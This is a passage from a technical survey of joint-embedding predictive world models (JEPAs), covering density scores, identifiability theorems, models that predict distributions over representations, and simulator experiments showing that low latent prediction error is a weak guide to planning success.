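The slope argument assumed that no two inputs share an output. An encoder that turns 150,000 numbers into 192 cannot meet that condition for arbitrary images, and Balestriero and colleagues use a more general formula, in which the density of an output z adds up contributions from its whole level set:

p_Z(z) = ∫ p_X(u) / (σ₁(u) · σ₂(u) · … · σ_r(u)) du, over all inputs u with f(u) = z

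Gaussian representations fix only the value of this integral. An encoder may stretch one part of a level set more than the density warrants and another part less, as long as the integral keeps that value. Under the paper's lemma, the encoder must therefore learn the density "up to mean-preserving rescaling within each level-set".

JEPA-SCORE can miss large differences in data density even when the encoder's output is exactly Gaussian. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with standard normal distributions, and let the encoder be f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Its output is exactly Gaussian, so a Gaussian anti-collapse term does not penalize it. Its Jacobian is (1, 0) everywhere, and the only singular value is 1, so JEPA-SCORE is log 1 = 0 for every input. The true log density is −½(x₁² + x₂²) plus a constant, so it is 50 nats lower at (0, 10) than at (0, 0), although both points get the same score. Restoring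 the omitted output density would correct the score for x₁, but nothing computed from this encoder can correct it for x₂.

The main theorem narrows this gap by using the prediction term. It treats each training image as a transformed view of an original. If the prediction loss reaches zero, all views of one original have the same representation. Averaging over the views then gives the density of the originals, up to a constant factor.

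Applying this to a world model raises two problems. First, zero loss makes views of one original share a representation, but it does not stop two different originals from sharing one, as happens when an encoder drops the lamp. Second, a world model's views are successive frames. If the next frame is partly random, the prediction loss can reach zero only if the encoder drops everything random, so the theorem's ideal case is also the one where the encoder has dropped the most. In addition, I-JEPA and DINOv2 prevent collapse by distillation and have no loss term that tests whether the representations are Gaussian. *LeJEPA* adds such a term and reports successful training with models of close to a billion parameters, but even there the representations are only approximately Gaussian.

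JEPA-SCORE also rates inputs, not predictions. It uses only the encoder, without the predictor, the past frames or the action. If cars turn left 70% of the time, a frame with a car on the right branch may score as slightly less familiar than one with a car on the left, but the score cannot give the probability of a right turn for a car with a particular approach and speed. A monitor can compute the score from the current frame, before the robot moves, whereas latent error can be computed only once the next frame arrives.

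Calculating that number takes a lot of computation. Park and Um found the exact calculation impractical inside an image generator, so they approximated it with about ten of the largest singular values. This was enough to steer the generator, but it leaves out most of the terms in the sum.

### Confidence scores and rare cells

*LevyScore*, a related method that needs less computation, avoids the problem by looking at the representation itself. It rates an input by how far its embedding departs from the distribution that pretraining aimed for, and it needs neither the pretraining data nor any data from the later task. In tests where a system declined to answer on its least confident inputs, filtering by LevyScore gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the share of inputs answered than earlier methods did, across several data sets and probes.

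This is evidence that the score can be used to identify inputs that are likely to cause trouble. However, the result is a ranking, and it concerns the answers of a classifier built on the encoder, not forecasts of what comes next. Because the score depends only on the embedding, it is the same for every input in a level set.

Karin, Bakulin and Yosef (2026) apply JEPA-SCORE to biology in *LeCellModel*. They train a small JEPA with SIGReg on gene-expression data, which record how active thousands of genes are in each of many single cells. The network is small enough that computing the Jacobian for JEPA-SCORE is practical. They estimate that a model with over 100 million parameters would need about 2,000 times as much computation per cell.

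They use the score to compare cells of the same type. They do not treat it as a calibrated log density, because sparse counts and corrections for differences between laboratories violate the original assumptions. In a set of heart cells, however, the average score for each cell type did follow that type's abundance, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

In the best test, which had a known answer, Karin and colleagues mixed immune cells that had responded to a signalling protein with resting cells, so that the responding cells made up 1% to 10% of the total, and trained a model without labels. For three combinations of protein and cell type with a well-established response, JEPA-SCORE picked out the responding cells better than seven other anomaly scores whenever they made up more than 1%. Two common measures of how isolated a point is did worse than chance when applied to the model's own embeddings.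 In this case, how the encoder stretched its input was useful for finding the responding cells, but the position of the embedding was misleading, which is a reason to be careful about extending LevyScore's results to new kinds of data.

They then looked for unusual cells in lungs scarred by pulmonary fibrosis. In one group of CD4 T cells with low scores, 34.7% of the cells came from patients, compared with 5.3% of all CD4 T cells. The group's gene activity matched a state previously described only in tumours.

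These discoveries are useful, but a biologist can follow up a low score with other measurements, and a robot usually cannot. Karin and colleagues write that they "cannot yet separate model uncertainty from genuine rarity". They also propose that a rare state scores low partly because a few genes are enough to predict it, which would make the score depend on predictability as well as density.

### When a JEPA recovers the world's variables

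Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, consider N variables of the world, such as the position of a block or the angle of a joint, collected in a vector v. An unknown process, such as a camera, turns v into an image without losing any of the variables, and the encoder turns the image into N numbers, z. The model is linearly identifiable if z = Av for some invertible matrix A. A linear probe can then read every variable exactly from z, so the encoder has dropped none of them.

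Their theorem assumes a particular world. The variables are independent standard Gaussians, and from one moment to the next each changes according to

v′ = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value persists. All variables share the same ρ. Training minimises the average squared distance between the representations of successive images, with no predictor, while requiring z to be a standard Gaussian. Under these conditions the loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that value only if z = Qv, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

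The proof shows that every nonlinearity raises the loss. If ρ = 0.9, an output equal to one of the variables has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value and adds 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the loss. The square of a variable, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 with its next value, so it adds 0.38. A cubic component has a correlation of 0.9³, and the correlation keeps falling as the degree rises. Any function of Gaussian variables is a sum of such components, so N outputs add the least loss when they are the N variables themselves, in some rotation. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument, taking some standard background results as given.

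In this world the JEPA keeps all the variables, and planning by distance in the representation provably gives the same plans as planning by distance in the true variables. But the assumptions exclude the difficult cases. The next representation has a single bell-shaped distribution around ρz, with the same width everywhere, which is the case in which squared error agrees with log loss. A car that must go either left or right doesn't follow such a distribution, and neither does a lamp that is either on or off and whose next state is independent of its present one.

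Training never reaches the exact minimum, so they also proved an approximate version. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and ε the deviation of the outputs' covariance from the ideal. Then some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

E‖z − Qv‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

An encoder that has completely lost one variable has an error of at least 1 on the left side, because all of that variable's variance is missing. A bound below 1 therefore guarantees that the encoder retains some information about every variable. With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this requires δ to be no more than about 0.1. For 192 variables the minimum loss is 38.4, so training would have to get within about 0.3% of it. An auditor would also need to know ρ to calculate δ, and ρ is a property of the world that can't be determined from the loss.

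### Worlds that break the assumptions

The requirement of equal predictability is strict, because even a modest difference can favor an encoder that loses one of the variables. Suppose a slow variable has a correlation of ρ = 0.95 with its next value, a fast one has ρ = 0.85, and the encoder has two outputs, which the anti-collapse term requires only to be uncorrelated with variance 1. Keeping both variables gives a loss of 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90 with its next value, so keeping the slow variable and its square, and losing the fast variable, gives a lower loss of 0.10 + 0.195 = 0.295. Klindt and colleagues saw this swap when they trained on variables with unequal ρ. To rule it out, the fastest variable must change less than twice as fast as the slowest, where speed means −ln ρ.

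This also fits Pendharkar's finding that widening the representation barely helped it retain the flickering patch. An encoder can fill the extra outputs with increasingly complex functions of whatever is easiest to predict.

Encoders can also recover the world's variables less well when trained on recordings of purposeful behaviour. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process of the theorem, with ρ = 0.99, a linear readout explained 95% of the variance in the angles. When they used recordings of an arm trying to reach targets, with pairs of adjacent frames, the readout explained 71% of the variance for one joint and none for the other. Taking frames eight steps apart raised this to about 80% and 78%, but larger gaps lowered it again for the first joint. In the recordings, the angles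 were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds, and the angles wrapped around at their limits. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk, which is much less practical for a car than for a simulated arm.

They also proved that the Gaussian is the only distribution with this guarantee among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and statistics that do not change over time. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis et al., 2026) showed that other distributions can work for variables that do not lie on a straight line. For example, the direction from which a camera views an object lies on a sphere, and a JEPA recovers it up to rotation if the anti-collapse term pushes representations to spread evenly over a sphere. In the paper's experiments, a target of the wrong shape distorted the variables, so someone has to know the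 shape of the space the variables lie in before training starts.

The number of variables in the world also matters, and builders rarely know it. When Klindt and colleagues gave encoders too few outputs for a world with eight variables, the encoders kept as many dimensions as they had outputs and lost the rest. Which dimensions survive remains an open question. The effective number of directions in which the representation varied equalled the number of outputs until there were enough for all eight variables, then fell below it. A match between the two numbers was therefore a warning sign that needed no labels. The sign is less reliable in more complicated worlds. The widest version of Pendharkar's representation varied in far fewer directions than it had outputs, and still omitted the patch.

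Even a perfect result leaves the variables mixed together. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose representation mixes a cup's position with a knife's. A linear probe trained with labels can separate the two, but a monitor that watches one output at a time can't. The distribution of the representations doesn't reveal the mixing, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged. The paper's method searches for the rotation in which the observations depend on the individual outputs as sparsely as possible, and it needs no decoder or labels. The paper proves that this isolates each variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and their effects do not cancel. The method can be applied to a model that is already trained, but it can separate only the variables that the encoder kept.

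Klindt and colleagues' theorems do not cover learned dynamics with actions, which a robot's world model needs. In a small test without actions, adding a predictor barely changed recovery, which was 0.987 or 0.988 with the predictor and 0.989 without it. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) covers the case with actions and notes that accurate prediction does not in general mean that a model has recovered the causes of what it observes. It proves that a JEPA can recover each cause separately under further assumptions. Its implementation gives each variable Gaussian noise around a predicted value that depends on the action, so it too has only one peak where the car at the fork needs two.

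## Models that predict a distribution over representations

A JEPA trained on squared error assumes that the next representation follows a bell curve of fixed width, but the model doesn't output this distribution. In 2026 several researchers built models that learn the distribution instead, so that each prediction includes a spread. Only some of them compared the predicted spread with their models' actual errors.

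### Squared error as a bell curve of fixed width

Suppose a model holds that the next representation z follows a Gaussian centred on its prediction ẑ, with the same variance σ² in each of d directions. Its log loss is

−log p(z | ẑ) = ‖z − ẑ‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) ln(2πσ²)

If σ is fixed, the second term is a constant and the first is the squared latent error multiplied by a constant. Minimising the log loss is then the same as minimising the squared latent error. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) uses this equivalence to interpret an ordinary JEPA as a probabilistic model that outputs only the centre of its distribution.

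If a scene has two equally likely futures, which the encoder represents as +1 and −1, the best single prediction is their average, 0. That matches neither future and has a squared error of 1 whichever one happens. The predictor would also return 0 for a scene whose next representation is always exactly 0, so its output doesn't show whether a scene has two possible futures or one.

The smallest fix is to have the predictor also output a variance v. The log loss in each direction is then (z − ẑ)² / (2v) + ½ ln v, plus a constant. A small v increases the penalty for errors, while a large v increases the ½ ln v term regardless of the error, so the loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error. That is 1 in the first scene and close to 0 in the second, so a user can tell the scenes apart. But the predicted distribution for the first scene still has the wrong shape, because a Gaussian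 with mean 0 and variance 1 gives the impossible outcome a density of 0.40 and each of the real ones 0.24.

### VJEPA and its Bayesian version

Huang's Variational JEPA (VJEPA) makes this repair and also turns the target encoder's output into a distribution, q. The loss is

loss = E[−log p(z | context)] + β · KL(q(z | target) ‖ N(0, I))

where z is a sample from q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they match. The first term trains the predicted mean and spread. It also rewards shrinking, because densities rise when every representation and every spread gets smaller together, and the second term is there to resist this. Whether it succeeds depends on β. If q is the same narrow Gaussian for every target, both terms vary with the logarithm of its width, and for β below 1 the loss falls without limit as the width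 goes to zero.

Huang proves that a collapsed context encoder cannot be a global optimum if the target encoder gives different distributions to at least some targets. But the target encoder is a slowly updated copy of the context encoder, so the proof assumes much of what it is meant to show.

VJEPA predicts several steps ahead by drawing samples and running each one forward, which produces a set of possible trajectories. The framework allows distributions with several peaks, such as mixtures, so it could represent both branches of a fork.

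The Bayesian version, BJEPA, multiplies the predicted distribution by a second one that expresses a goal or a physical constraint, then rescales the product. Users can change the goal without retraining, but the spread of the result is easy to misread. If the learned dynamics give a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the goal is a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 1, the product is a Gaussian with mean 5 and variance ½. The variance would also be ½ if the two means were equal. So even when the prediction and the goal conflict severely, the product is narrower than either, and it is centred where neither puts much probability. A forecast requires the spread from before the multiplication.

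Huang first tested both models on a small linear system with a "noisy TV", a source of strong random signals irrelevant to the task. Both models filtered out the noise, which overwhelmed the generative baselines. The version of *VJEPA* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML adds nonlinear and image-based benchmarks, the STL-10 photographs and a simulated running cheetah, on which the model was again more robust to distraction than models that reconstruct. These main results show which content the encoder keeps, but they don't establish whether the predicted spreads match the errors. As with the lamp, once the encoder has dropped the television, the predictor has no distribution over what is on it.

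### Var-JEPA and the "rhetorical" divide

Gögl and Yau (2026), in *Var-JEPA*, argue that the separation between JEPAs and generative models is "largely rhetorical rather than structural". They match the parts of a JEPA to those of a generative model made of two linked variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that outputs a distribution over representations and a decoder that reconstructs the input from a sample of that distribution. The JEPA's predictor becomes the part that gives a distribution over the target's representation before the model sees the target. On this view, an ordinary JEPA is the case in which each distribution is a single point and anti-collapse devices replace the decoders.

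Their own model puts the decoders back. Its loss has five terms:

- the log loss for reconstructing the context x from its representation;
- the log loss for reconstructing the target y from its representation;
- a KL term that keeps the context's representation near a standard Gaussian;
- a similar KL term for an auxiliary variable z;
- a KL term between the target encoder's distribution and the predictor's.

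When all five terms have equal weight, their sum is an upper bound on −log p(x, y), the log loss on the observations. Unlike a JEPA's loss, this loss therefore includes a penalty for content that the representation omits.

A JEPA may have the basic structure of a generative model, but it lacks the decoders, which made a large difference in Gögl and Yau's simulation with observations of 32 numbers. They used a linear probe to predict which of two groups each case came from. With the full loss, the probe's accuracy on the target's representation was 0.993. Without the decoders' two reconstruction terms, it was 0.543, close to chance. Replacing those terms with SIGReg raised it only to 0.821.

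For a table of census records, the final weights were 1 for reconstructing the target and 0.00001 for the term that trains the predictor's distribution. Gögl and Yau acknowledge that with weights like these, the loss is no longer a bound on any likelihood.

They did test the uncertainty estimates, using seven tables of data. Five came from real sources and had between 10,000 and about 49,000 rows. The other two had 10,000 rows each, and their ambiguity was controlled. One was simulated, and the other contained handwritten digits mixed with varying amounts of random noise. They compared the spread of the representation with two standard methods applied to the same frozen representations. The first, dropout, runs one classifier many times with random parts switched off. The second, an ensemble, trains five classifiers and measures how uncertain their combined answer is.

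| Test | Var-JEPA's spread | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: rank correlation with added noise | 0.949 | 0.379 | 0.444 |
| Simulated table: rank correlation with ambiguity | 0.640 | 0.560 | 0.586 |
| Digits: average error rate when abstaining | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| Simulated table: average error rate when abstaining | 0.209 | 0.013 | 0.011 |

The lower two rows show a system's error rate when it declines its least certain cases, averaged over every possible share of cases answered. Var-JEPA's spread was the best indicator of how corrupted an input was, but a much poorer indicator of whether the answer would be wrong. The other two methods used classifiers trained on labels, which puts Var-JEPA at some disadvantage in this comparison.

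Abstaining did help on real data. Setting aside the most uncertain half of the census records raised one classifier's accuracy from 0.852 to 0.921. On credit-card defaults, the same step raised accuracy from 0.818 to 0.841 but lowered a score that gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight from 0.797 to 0.780, perhaps because the confident half contained mostly easy non-defaulters. In all these tests the encoder received the row as input, so the results are little evidence of whether the predictor's spread would be right for something that has not happened yet.

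### Heavy tails and mixtures

Oji and Fieguth (2026), in *Joint Embedding Variational Bayes*, work with two altered versions of the same photograph. Their Variational Joint Embedding infers a distribution from one version and scores the representation of the other under it. The score treats the direction of the representation and its length separately, and uses a Student-t distribution for each, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. For an error Δ in length the penalty is

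((ν + 1)/2) · ln(1 + Δ²/ν)

where ν sets how heavy the tails are. With ν = 5, an error of 10 costs 9.1 nats, while a Gaussian of variance 1 would charge 50. A few badly matched pairs therefore have less influence on training.

A Student-t distribution has heavy tails but only one peak. If two outcomes are far enough apart, the best-fitting Student-t of fixed width is centered close to one of them instead of halfway between.

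Oji and Fieguth also criticise earlier attempts to attach uncertainty to such representations. One gave each image a single concentration value, and lowering it weakened the penalty on difficult pairs. That value could end up controlling how strictly the model treats an image without indicating which features are uncertain. Oji and Fieguth's model has a separate variance for every feature and uses it both to draw samples and to score direction.

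They trained on datasets as large as ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs, and tested the likelihoods by using them to detect images unlike the training data, with strong results. This supports using the score to flag unfamiliar inputs, as JEPA-SCORE does, but it does not test whether the predicted variance matches the size of the error. The two versions also come from the same picture, so the task does not involve predicting the future.

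A second paper by Huang models context and target together. Huang (2026), in *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trains a joint density, whose log loss splits in two:

−log p(z_c, z_t) = −log p(z_t | z_c) − log p(z_c)

The first term scores the prediction of the target z_t from the context z_c. The second measures how unusual the context is, and a monitor could compute it before the next frame arrives. This is the term that ought to rise at the flooded fork.

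A single joint Gaussian still gives predictions with only one peak, so Huang extends the method to mixtures of Gaussians. For the futures at +1 and −1, a mixture can put half its probability in a narrow peak at each and almost none at 0.

Training these models can fail in a way Huang calls the Mahalanobis Trace Trap. The Gaussian log loss contains the squared distance zᵀS⁻¹z, where S is the covariance matrix. If S is computed from the same batch of centred vectors z that the loss is scoring, the average of this term equals the number of dimensions, whatever the vectors are. For two representations of 192 numbers each, it is always 384. Because this average is constant, the term cannot pull each context towards its own target as intended. Huang's remedies include learned mixture centres and a network that outputs a new mixture for each context.

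The experiments cover artificial data with ambiguous targets, classification on CIFAR-10, and image generation from handwritten digits. On the artificial data, the mixtures recovered distributions with several branches. The correct answer is known there, so this result checks the shape of the forecast. Neither of the other two experiments compares a forecast's spread with its errors.

### S-JEPA's sampled predictions

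LeCun's original design had an auxiliary variable z to stand for whatever the context does not reveal, and LeWorldModel does without it. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, brought it back for still images. Their S-JEPA hides parts of a photograph, as I-JEPA does, and uses two small networks to handle z, a list of 128 numbers. One sees the visible part and the hidden part, and outputs a Gaussian over z. The other sees only the visible part. The loss is

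loss = E‖s_y − g(s_x, z)‖² + β · KL(q(z | s_x, s_y) ‖ p(z | s_x))

where g is the predictor, s_x and s_y are the representations of the visible and hidden parts, and z is drawn from q, the output of the first network. Without the KL term, z could simply carry the answer to the predictor. With it, the second network learns to cover the values of z that suit the various possible contents of the gap. After training, the model draws z from the second network and makes one prediction per draw.

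This design can represent the fork. The Gaussian over z has one peak, but a predictor that maps positive values to +1 and negative values to −1 produces a distribution with two. However, all hidden regions of an image share a single z.

The largest runs trained for 600 passes through ImageNet-1K. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured uncertainty as how much the predictions for each image patch varied across draws. Across all patches from 3,000 test images, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the actual prediction error. Within individual images, the correlation averaged 0.16 and was positive in 76% of them. The variation therefore gives some idea of which predictions are hard, but a user who relied on it to find the model's errors in a single image would often be misled. The uncertainty maps in the paper's illustrations were made with a different procedure that uses the full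 image as context, and with that procedure the average correlation within images was 0.08.

S-JEPA's predicted spread was also too narrow. Ideally, 5% of outcomes fall below the predicted 5th percentile, 10% below the 10th, and so on. S-JEPA missed these targets by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 24 for I-JEPA, which predicts no spread. One likely reason is that the variation between draws leaves out the fixed noise σ² that the squared-error term assumes around each prediction. Multiplying every spread by one number, fitted on 500 images, reduced the average miss to 7 points on another 500. The average log loss was then 0.63, compared with 0.98 for a model with the same predictions and one constant variance. This is the best evidence in any of these papers that a JEPA's predicted spread carries information about its errors.

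The encoder may benefit too. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested it on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects:

| Task | I-JEPA, smaller encoder | S-JEPA, smaller encoder | I-JEPA, larger encoder | S-JEPA, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 82.2% | 83.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Judging depth | 70.7% | 71.6% | 71.2% | 73.8% |

The S-JEPA paper suggests that predicting a distribution helps the encoder keep geometry that predicting a single best guess would suppress. Each S-JEPA figure comes from one training run, so the gains of about one point may be noise. In smaller experiments with repeated runs, I-JEPA did better when the predictor was shallow. A masked autoencoder scored highest on counting in the paper's comparison, at 90.5%, though it used an even larger encoder.

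S-JEPA is also relevant to Gögl and Yau's argument because it has a learned distribution and no decoder, yet still needs the usual protection against collapse. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues removed that protection in a test with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 1.2%.

Huang describes VJEPA as a generalisation of ensemble world models, with samples taking the place of separately trained networks. Giakoumoglou and colleagues in effect reject this, because they take disagreement within an ensemble to measure what the model doesn't know, and a learned distribution to describe the ambiguity of the scene. Their argument is stronger, since no number of samples from one network can show that a second network, trained on the same data, would have predicted something else. At the flooded fork, a learned variance is itself an extrapolation, and it can be small without justification.

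### A log score that depends on the encoder's units

A distribution over representations has a log score, so it may seem to offer what a likelihood offers. But it is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and the encoder sets the units. Suppose someone doubles every number in a 192-dimensional representation and adjusts the predictor to match. The model knows exactly what it knew before. The volume of any region has grown by a factor of 2¹⁹², so the log density falls by

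192 × ln 2 = 133 nats

on every prediction. In the alarm example, the overconfident model lost 82 nats more than the best possible one over a thousand steps. A change of units can swamp that difference in a single step.

The score can also improve without the model getting any better at predicting which outcome will occur. A mixture with equally weighted peaks at +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a log loss of −0.69 nats when the outcome is exactly one of the two. Each halving of the peaks' width lowers the loss by another 0.69 nats, but the model still gives both outcomes the same probability.

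An auditor can cancel the units by comparing two densities for the same representation. The difference

log p(z | context) − log p(z)

stays the same under any invertible change of the representation, and its average shows how much the context has helped. The comparison of 0.63 with 0.98 for S-JEPA works in the same way, since both models predict the same representation.

This does not help with content that the encoder dropped. If the representation omits the alarm, both densities omit it too. A model that keeps the alarm but assigns it a probability of one in a million scores below its own baseline, while a model that dropped the alarm scores zero on it and so looks better. Var-JEPA's decoders do penalize the omission, but for numerical data they use one noise level for the entire data set, so they cannot mark a particular alarm in a particular scene as uncertain.

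### Probabilities that an outsider can check

An outsider needs probabilities for events defined without reference to the encoder, such as "the car is on the left branch one second from now". A model that predicts a distribution over representations can supply them with the help of a readout, a small classifier trained on labelled frames to take a representation and return the probability that it shows the car on the left branch. The model samples many possible next representations, and the forecast is the average of the readout's probabilities over those samples. Multiplying every representation by two doesn't change the forecast, as long as the readout is adjusted to match.

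The original fork, where cars go left 70% of the time, shows why the distribution matters. The code z is −1 for left and +1 for right. The readout, 1/(1 + e^(5z)), gives the probability of left, and it assigns 99% probability to the correct branch when given a real car's code.

| Output of the predictor | Forecast for left |
|---|---|
| The single vector −0.4 | 88% |
| A Gaussian with mean −0.4 and variance 0.84 | 66% |
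| Samples, 70% at −1 and 30% at +1 | 70% |

A readout applied to an ordinary JEPA's averaged prediction is badly overconfident because it was trained on real cars, and no real car has the averaged value of −0.4. Even a single Gaussian with the correct variance gives nearly the correct answer, and samples from both branches recover the correct answer.

Sampling can miss rare events. If an alarm has a 1% chance of going off and the model draws 50 samples, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the alarm. A system that estimates probabilities by counting samples would then assign the alarm a probability of zero, and its log loss would be infinite if the alarm went off. The system needs to draw more samples or set a minimum probability.

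The decoder in Gögl and Yau's tabular model gives a probability for each category in a column such as occupation. Their uncertainty tests use the spread of the representation instead of these probabilities. A threshold on latent error could not replace the probabilities because it would not identify which event is likely, even if conformal methods set the threshold to guarantee a rate of false alarms.

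Scoring forecasts of named events can also expose dropped content. A readout trained on representations without the alarm will learn to predict a 1% chance every time. If the alarm is random, that is the best possible forecast and the model has lost nothing. If smoke usually comes first, a forecaster that uses the smoke will have a lower log loss, and an auditor can tell from the gap that the model is missing something. As with Pendharkar's patch, the auditor has to think of checking for the alarm, and here they also need enough labelled frames that contain it.

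## Simulator experiments on whether low error means a correct prediction

A simulator records the position of every object at every step, so researchers can compare a JEPA's prediction with the true state and with the output of its own encoder. They can also count how often a planner that uses the model reaches its goal. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small models on simple tasks such as pushing a block. They found that a low average latent error is weak evidence that a model is good for planning. Latent error was more informative when measured on plans the simulated robot had carried out.

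### Latent error in physical units

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, tested LeWorldModel, which represents each frame with 192 numbers. They trained a small decoder to turn those numbers into physical quantities, such as the position and angle of a block. The decoder learned only from the encoder's representations of real frames, and they froze it before using it on predictions. Applying the frozen decoder to the real and the predicted representation of the next frame gives three errors:

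- Representation error compares the true next state with the state decoded from the real next frame's representation. The predictor plays no part in it.
- Prediction error compares the true next state with the state decoded from the predicted representation.
- Excess error is the prediction error minus the representation error.

Each squared error is divided by the variance of the quantity in the training data, so always guessing the average state would score about 1. A perfect predictor has an excess error of zero even if the decoder is poor, because the decoder then receives the same input both times. If the representation error is almost as large as the prediction error, nearly all of the error arose before the predictor ran, so the test reveals little about the predictor.

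Cheung and He used three of LeWorldModel's original test environments: PushT, in which a pusher moves the T-shaped block, TwoRoom, with its two rooms joined by a door, and Cube, with the robot arm. The released models had these errors:

| Environment | Representation error | Prediction error | Latent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.0026 | 0.0033 | 1.12 |
| TwoRoom | 0.00003 | 0.0102 | 3.44 |
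| Cube | 0.2442 | 0.2449 | 0.86 |

Of the three models, Cube's had the lowest latent error but by far the highest physical error, so comparing them by latent error alone would have meant picking the wrong one as the most accurate. Almost all of Cube's physical error was representation error. Even from the real next frame, the decoder failed to recover about a quarter of the variance in the state, which fits the trouble Maes and colleagues had reading the cube's orientation. The decoded predictions for Cube were also less accurate than assuming that everything keeps moving at its current velocity.

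Latent error is a better guide within one environment. Across fifteen versions of the PushT model, average latent error and average excess error had a correlation of 0.85. But across the individual steps of one model, the correlation was 0.012 on PushT and −0.007 on Cube, so an unusually large latent error did not indicate an unusually large physical error on the same step. On TwoRoom, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.59. The decoder may account for part of this difference, since its own errors make up most of the physical error on PushT and Cube but almost none of it on TwoRoom.

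### Better predictions without better planning

Cheung and He then trained the released models for five more epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a version after each. They repeated this with three random seeds. For each version of the PushT model, they also ran the planner on 50 tasks with each of three planning seeds.

| Extra epochs | Prediction error | Latent error | Tasks solved | Tasks solved where training data were sparse |
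|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 1.12 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 0.84 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 0.81 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 0.79 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 0.77 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 0.77 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first extra epoch improved both prediction and planning. After that, the errors kept falling in every training run, but the success rate stayed flat. Across the fifteen versions saved from the first epoch onwards, planning success had a correlation of −0.010 with prediction error and −0.175 with latent error. If either error were a good guide to planning, its correlation would be strongly negative. Including the original model changes the correlation for prediction error to −0.88, almost entirely because of the improvement in the first epoch.

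The planner already solved 94% of its tasks, so it may have had little room to improve. To check this, Cheung and He divided the PushT workspace into an 8 × 8 grid and counted how often the block appeared in each cell in the training data. The original model solved 80% of tasks when the block started where data were sparse and 100% where data were dense, and it predicted the block's position less accurately in the sparse regions. Success in those regions also peaked after one epoch, despite the room to improve. Training the model on more examples from them brought no detectable gain in planning.

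The relationship between prediction error and success was no more consistent in the other environments. On TwoRoom, extra training cut prediction error by 93%, but success fell by 0.7 percentage points. On Cube, error fell by 0.3% and success rose by 1.1 points. Only the 4.9-point gain in success on PushT had a confidence interval that excluded zero.

These experiments could easily have missed small effects. Cheung and He estimate that an evaluation on 50 tasks cannot resolve differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The unmodified Cube model solved between 58% and 84% of its tasks, depending only on the planner's random seed. *VIScore* (2026), which proposes a quality measure for world models used in planning, warns that success rates from a single seed are heavily biased. The fifteen PushT versions covered only a 15% range of prediction error, and all the errors were for one step ahead,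 while a planner chains several predictions together. The correlation of −0.010 is therefore good evidence against choosing between similar versions of a model by their error, but much weaker evidence about large differences in error, which the first epoch suggests can matter.

### Errors shared by every action

A planner chooses between actions based on the differences between their predicted outcomes. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the position of a block on a track and the brightness of the room. Three possible pushes would move the block to positions 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The brightness would be 0 after each push, and the goal is position 3 with brightness 0.

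One model predicts all three positions correctly but always gives a brightness of 5. Its average squared error is 25, but the planner picks the push that reaches position 3, because the brightness error adds the same amount to every push's predicted distance from the goal. A second model gets the brightness right but reverses the positions, predicting 3, 2 and 1. Its average squared error is 2.7, and the planner picks the push that leaves the block furthest from the goal.

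Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated these two kinds of error in real models. For candidate action j, let p_j be the predicted representation and z_j the encoder's representation of the real outcome, and let p̄ and z̄ be their averages over all the candidates. Then

average of ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the error that all candidates share, and the second is the error in their differences. The shared error can change the planner's choice. If the first model had got the brightness right but placed the block 5 units too far along the track each time, it would have predicted positions 6, 7 and 8. Its squared error would still be 25, but the planner would now choose the push to position 1. In general, removing a shared error d changes the gap in cost between candidates i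 and j by 2⟨d, p_i − p_j⟩, so the effect depends on how much of the shared error lies along the directions in which the candidates differ.

Min and colleagues tested four models on each of four tasks. PLDM, PreJEPA and DINO-WM predict representations, and PreJEPA and DINO-WM use a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The fourth model, DreamerV3, is generative. The tasks were PushT, TwoRoom, Cube and Reacher, a two-jointed arm. For each task, the researchers took 256 starting states, ran 300 candidate action sequences from each in the simulator, and then used the true outcomes to repair the predictions in two ways. One repair removed only the shared error, and the other corrected only the differences. A real robot could not use either repair, because both require knowing the outcomes in advance.

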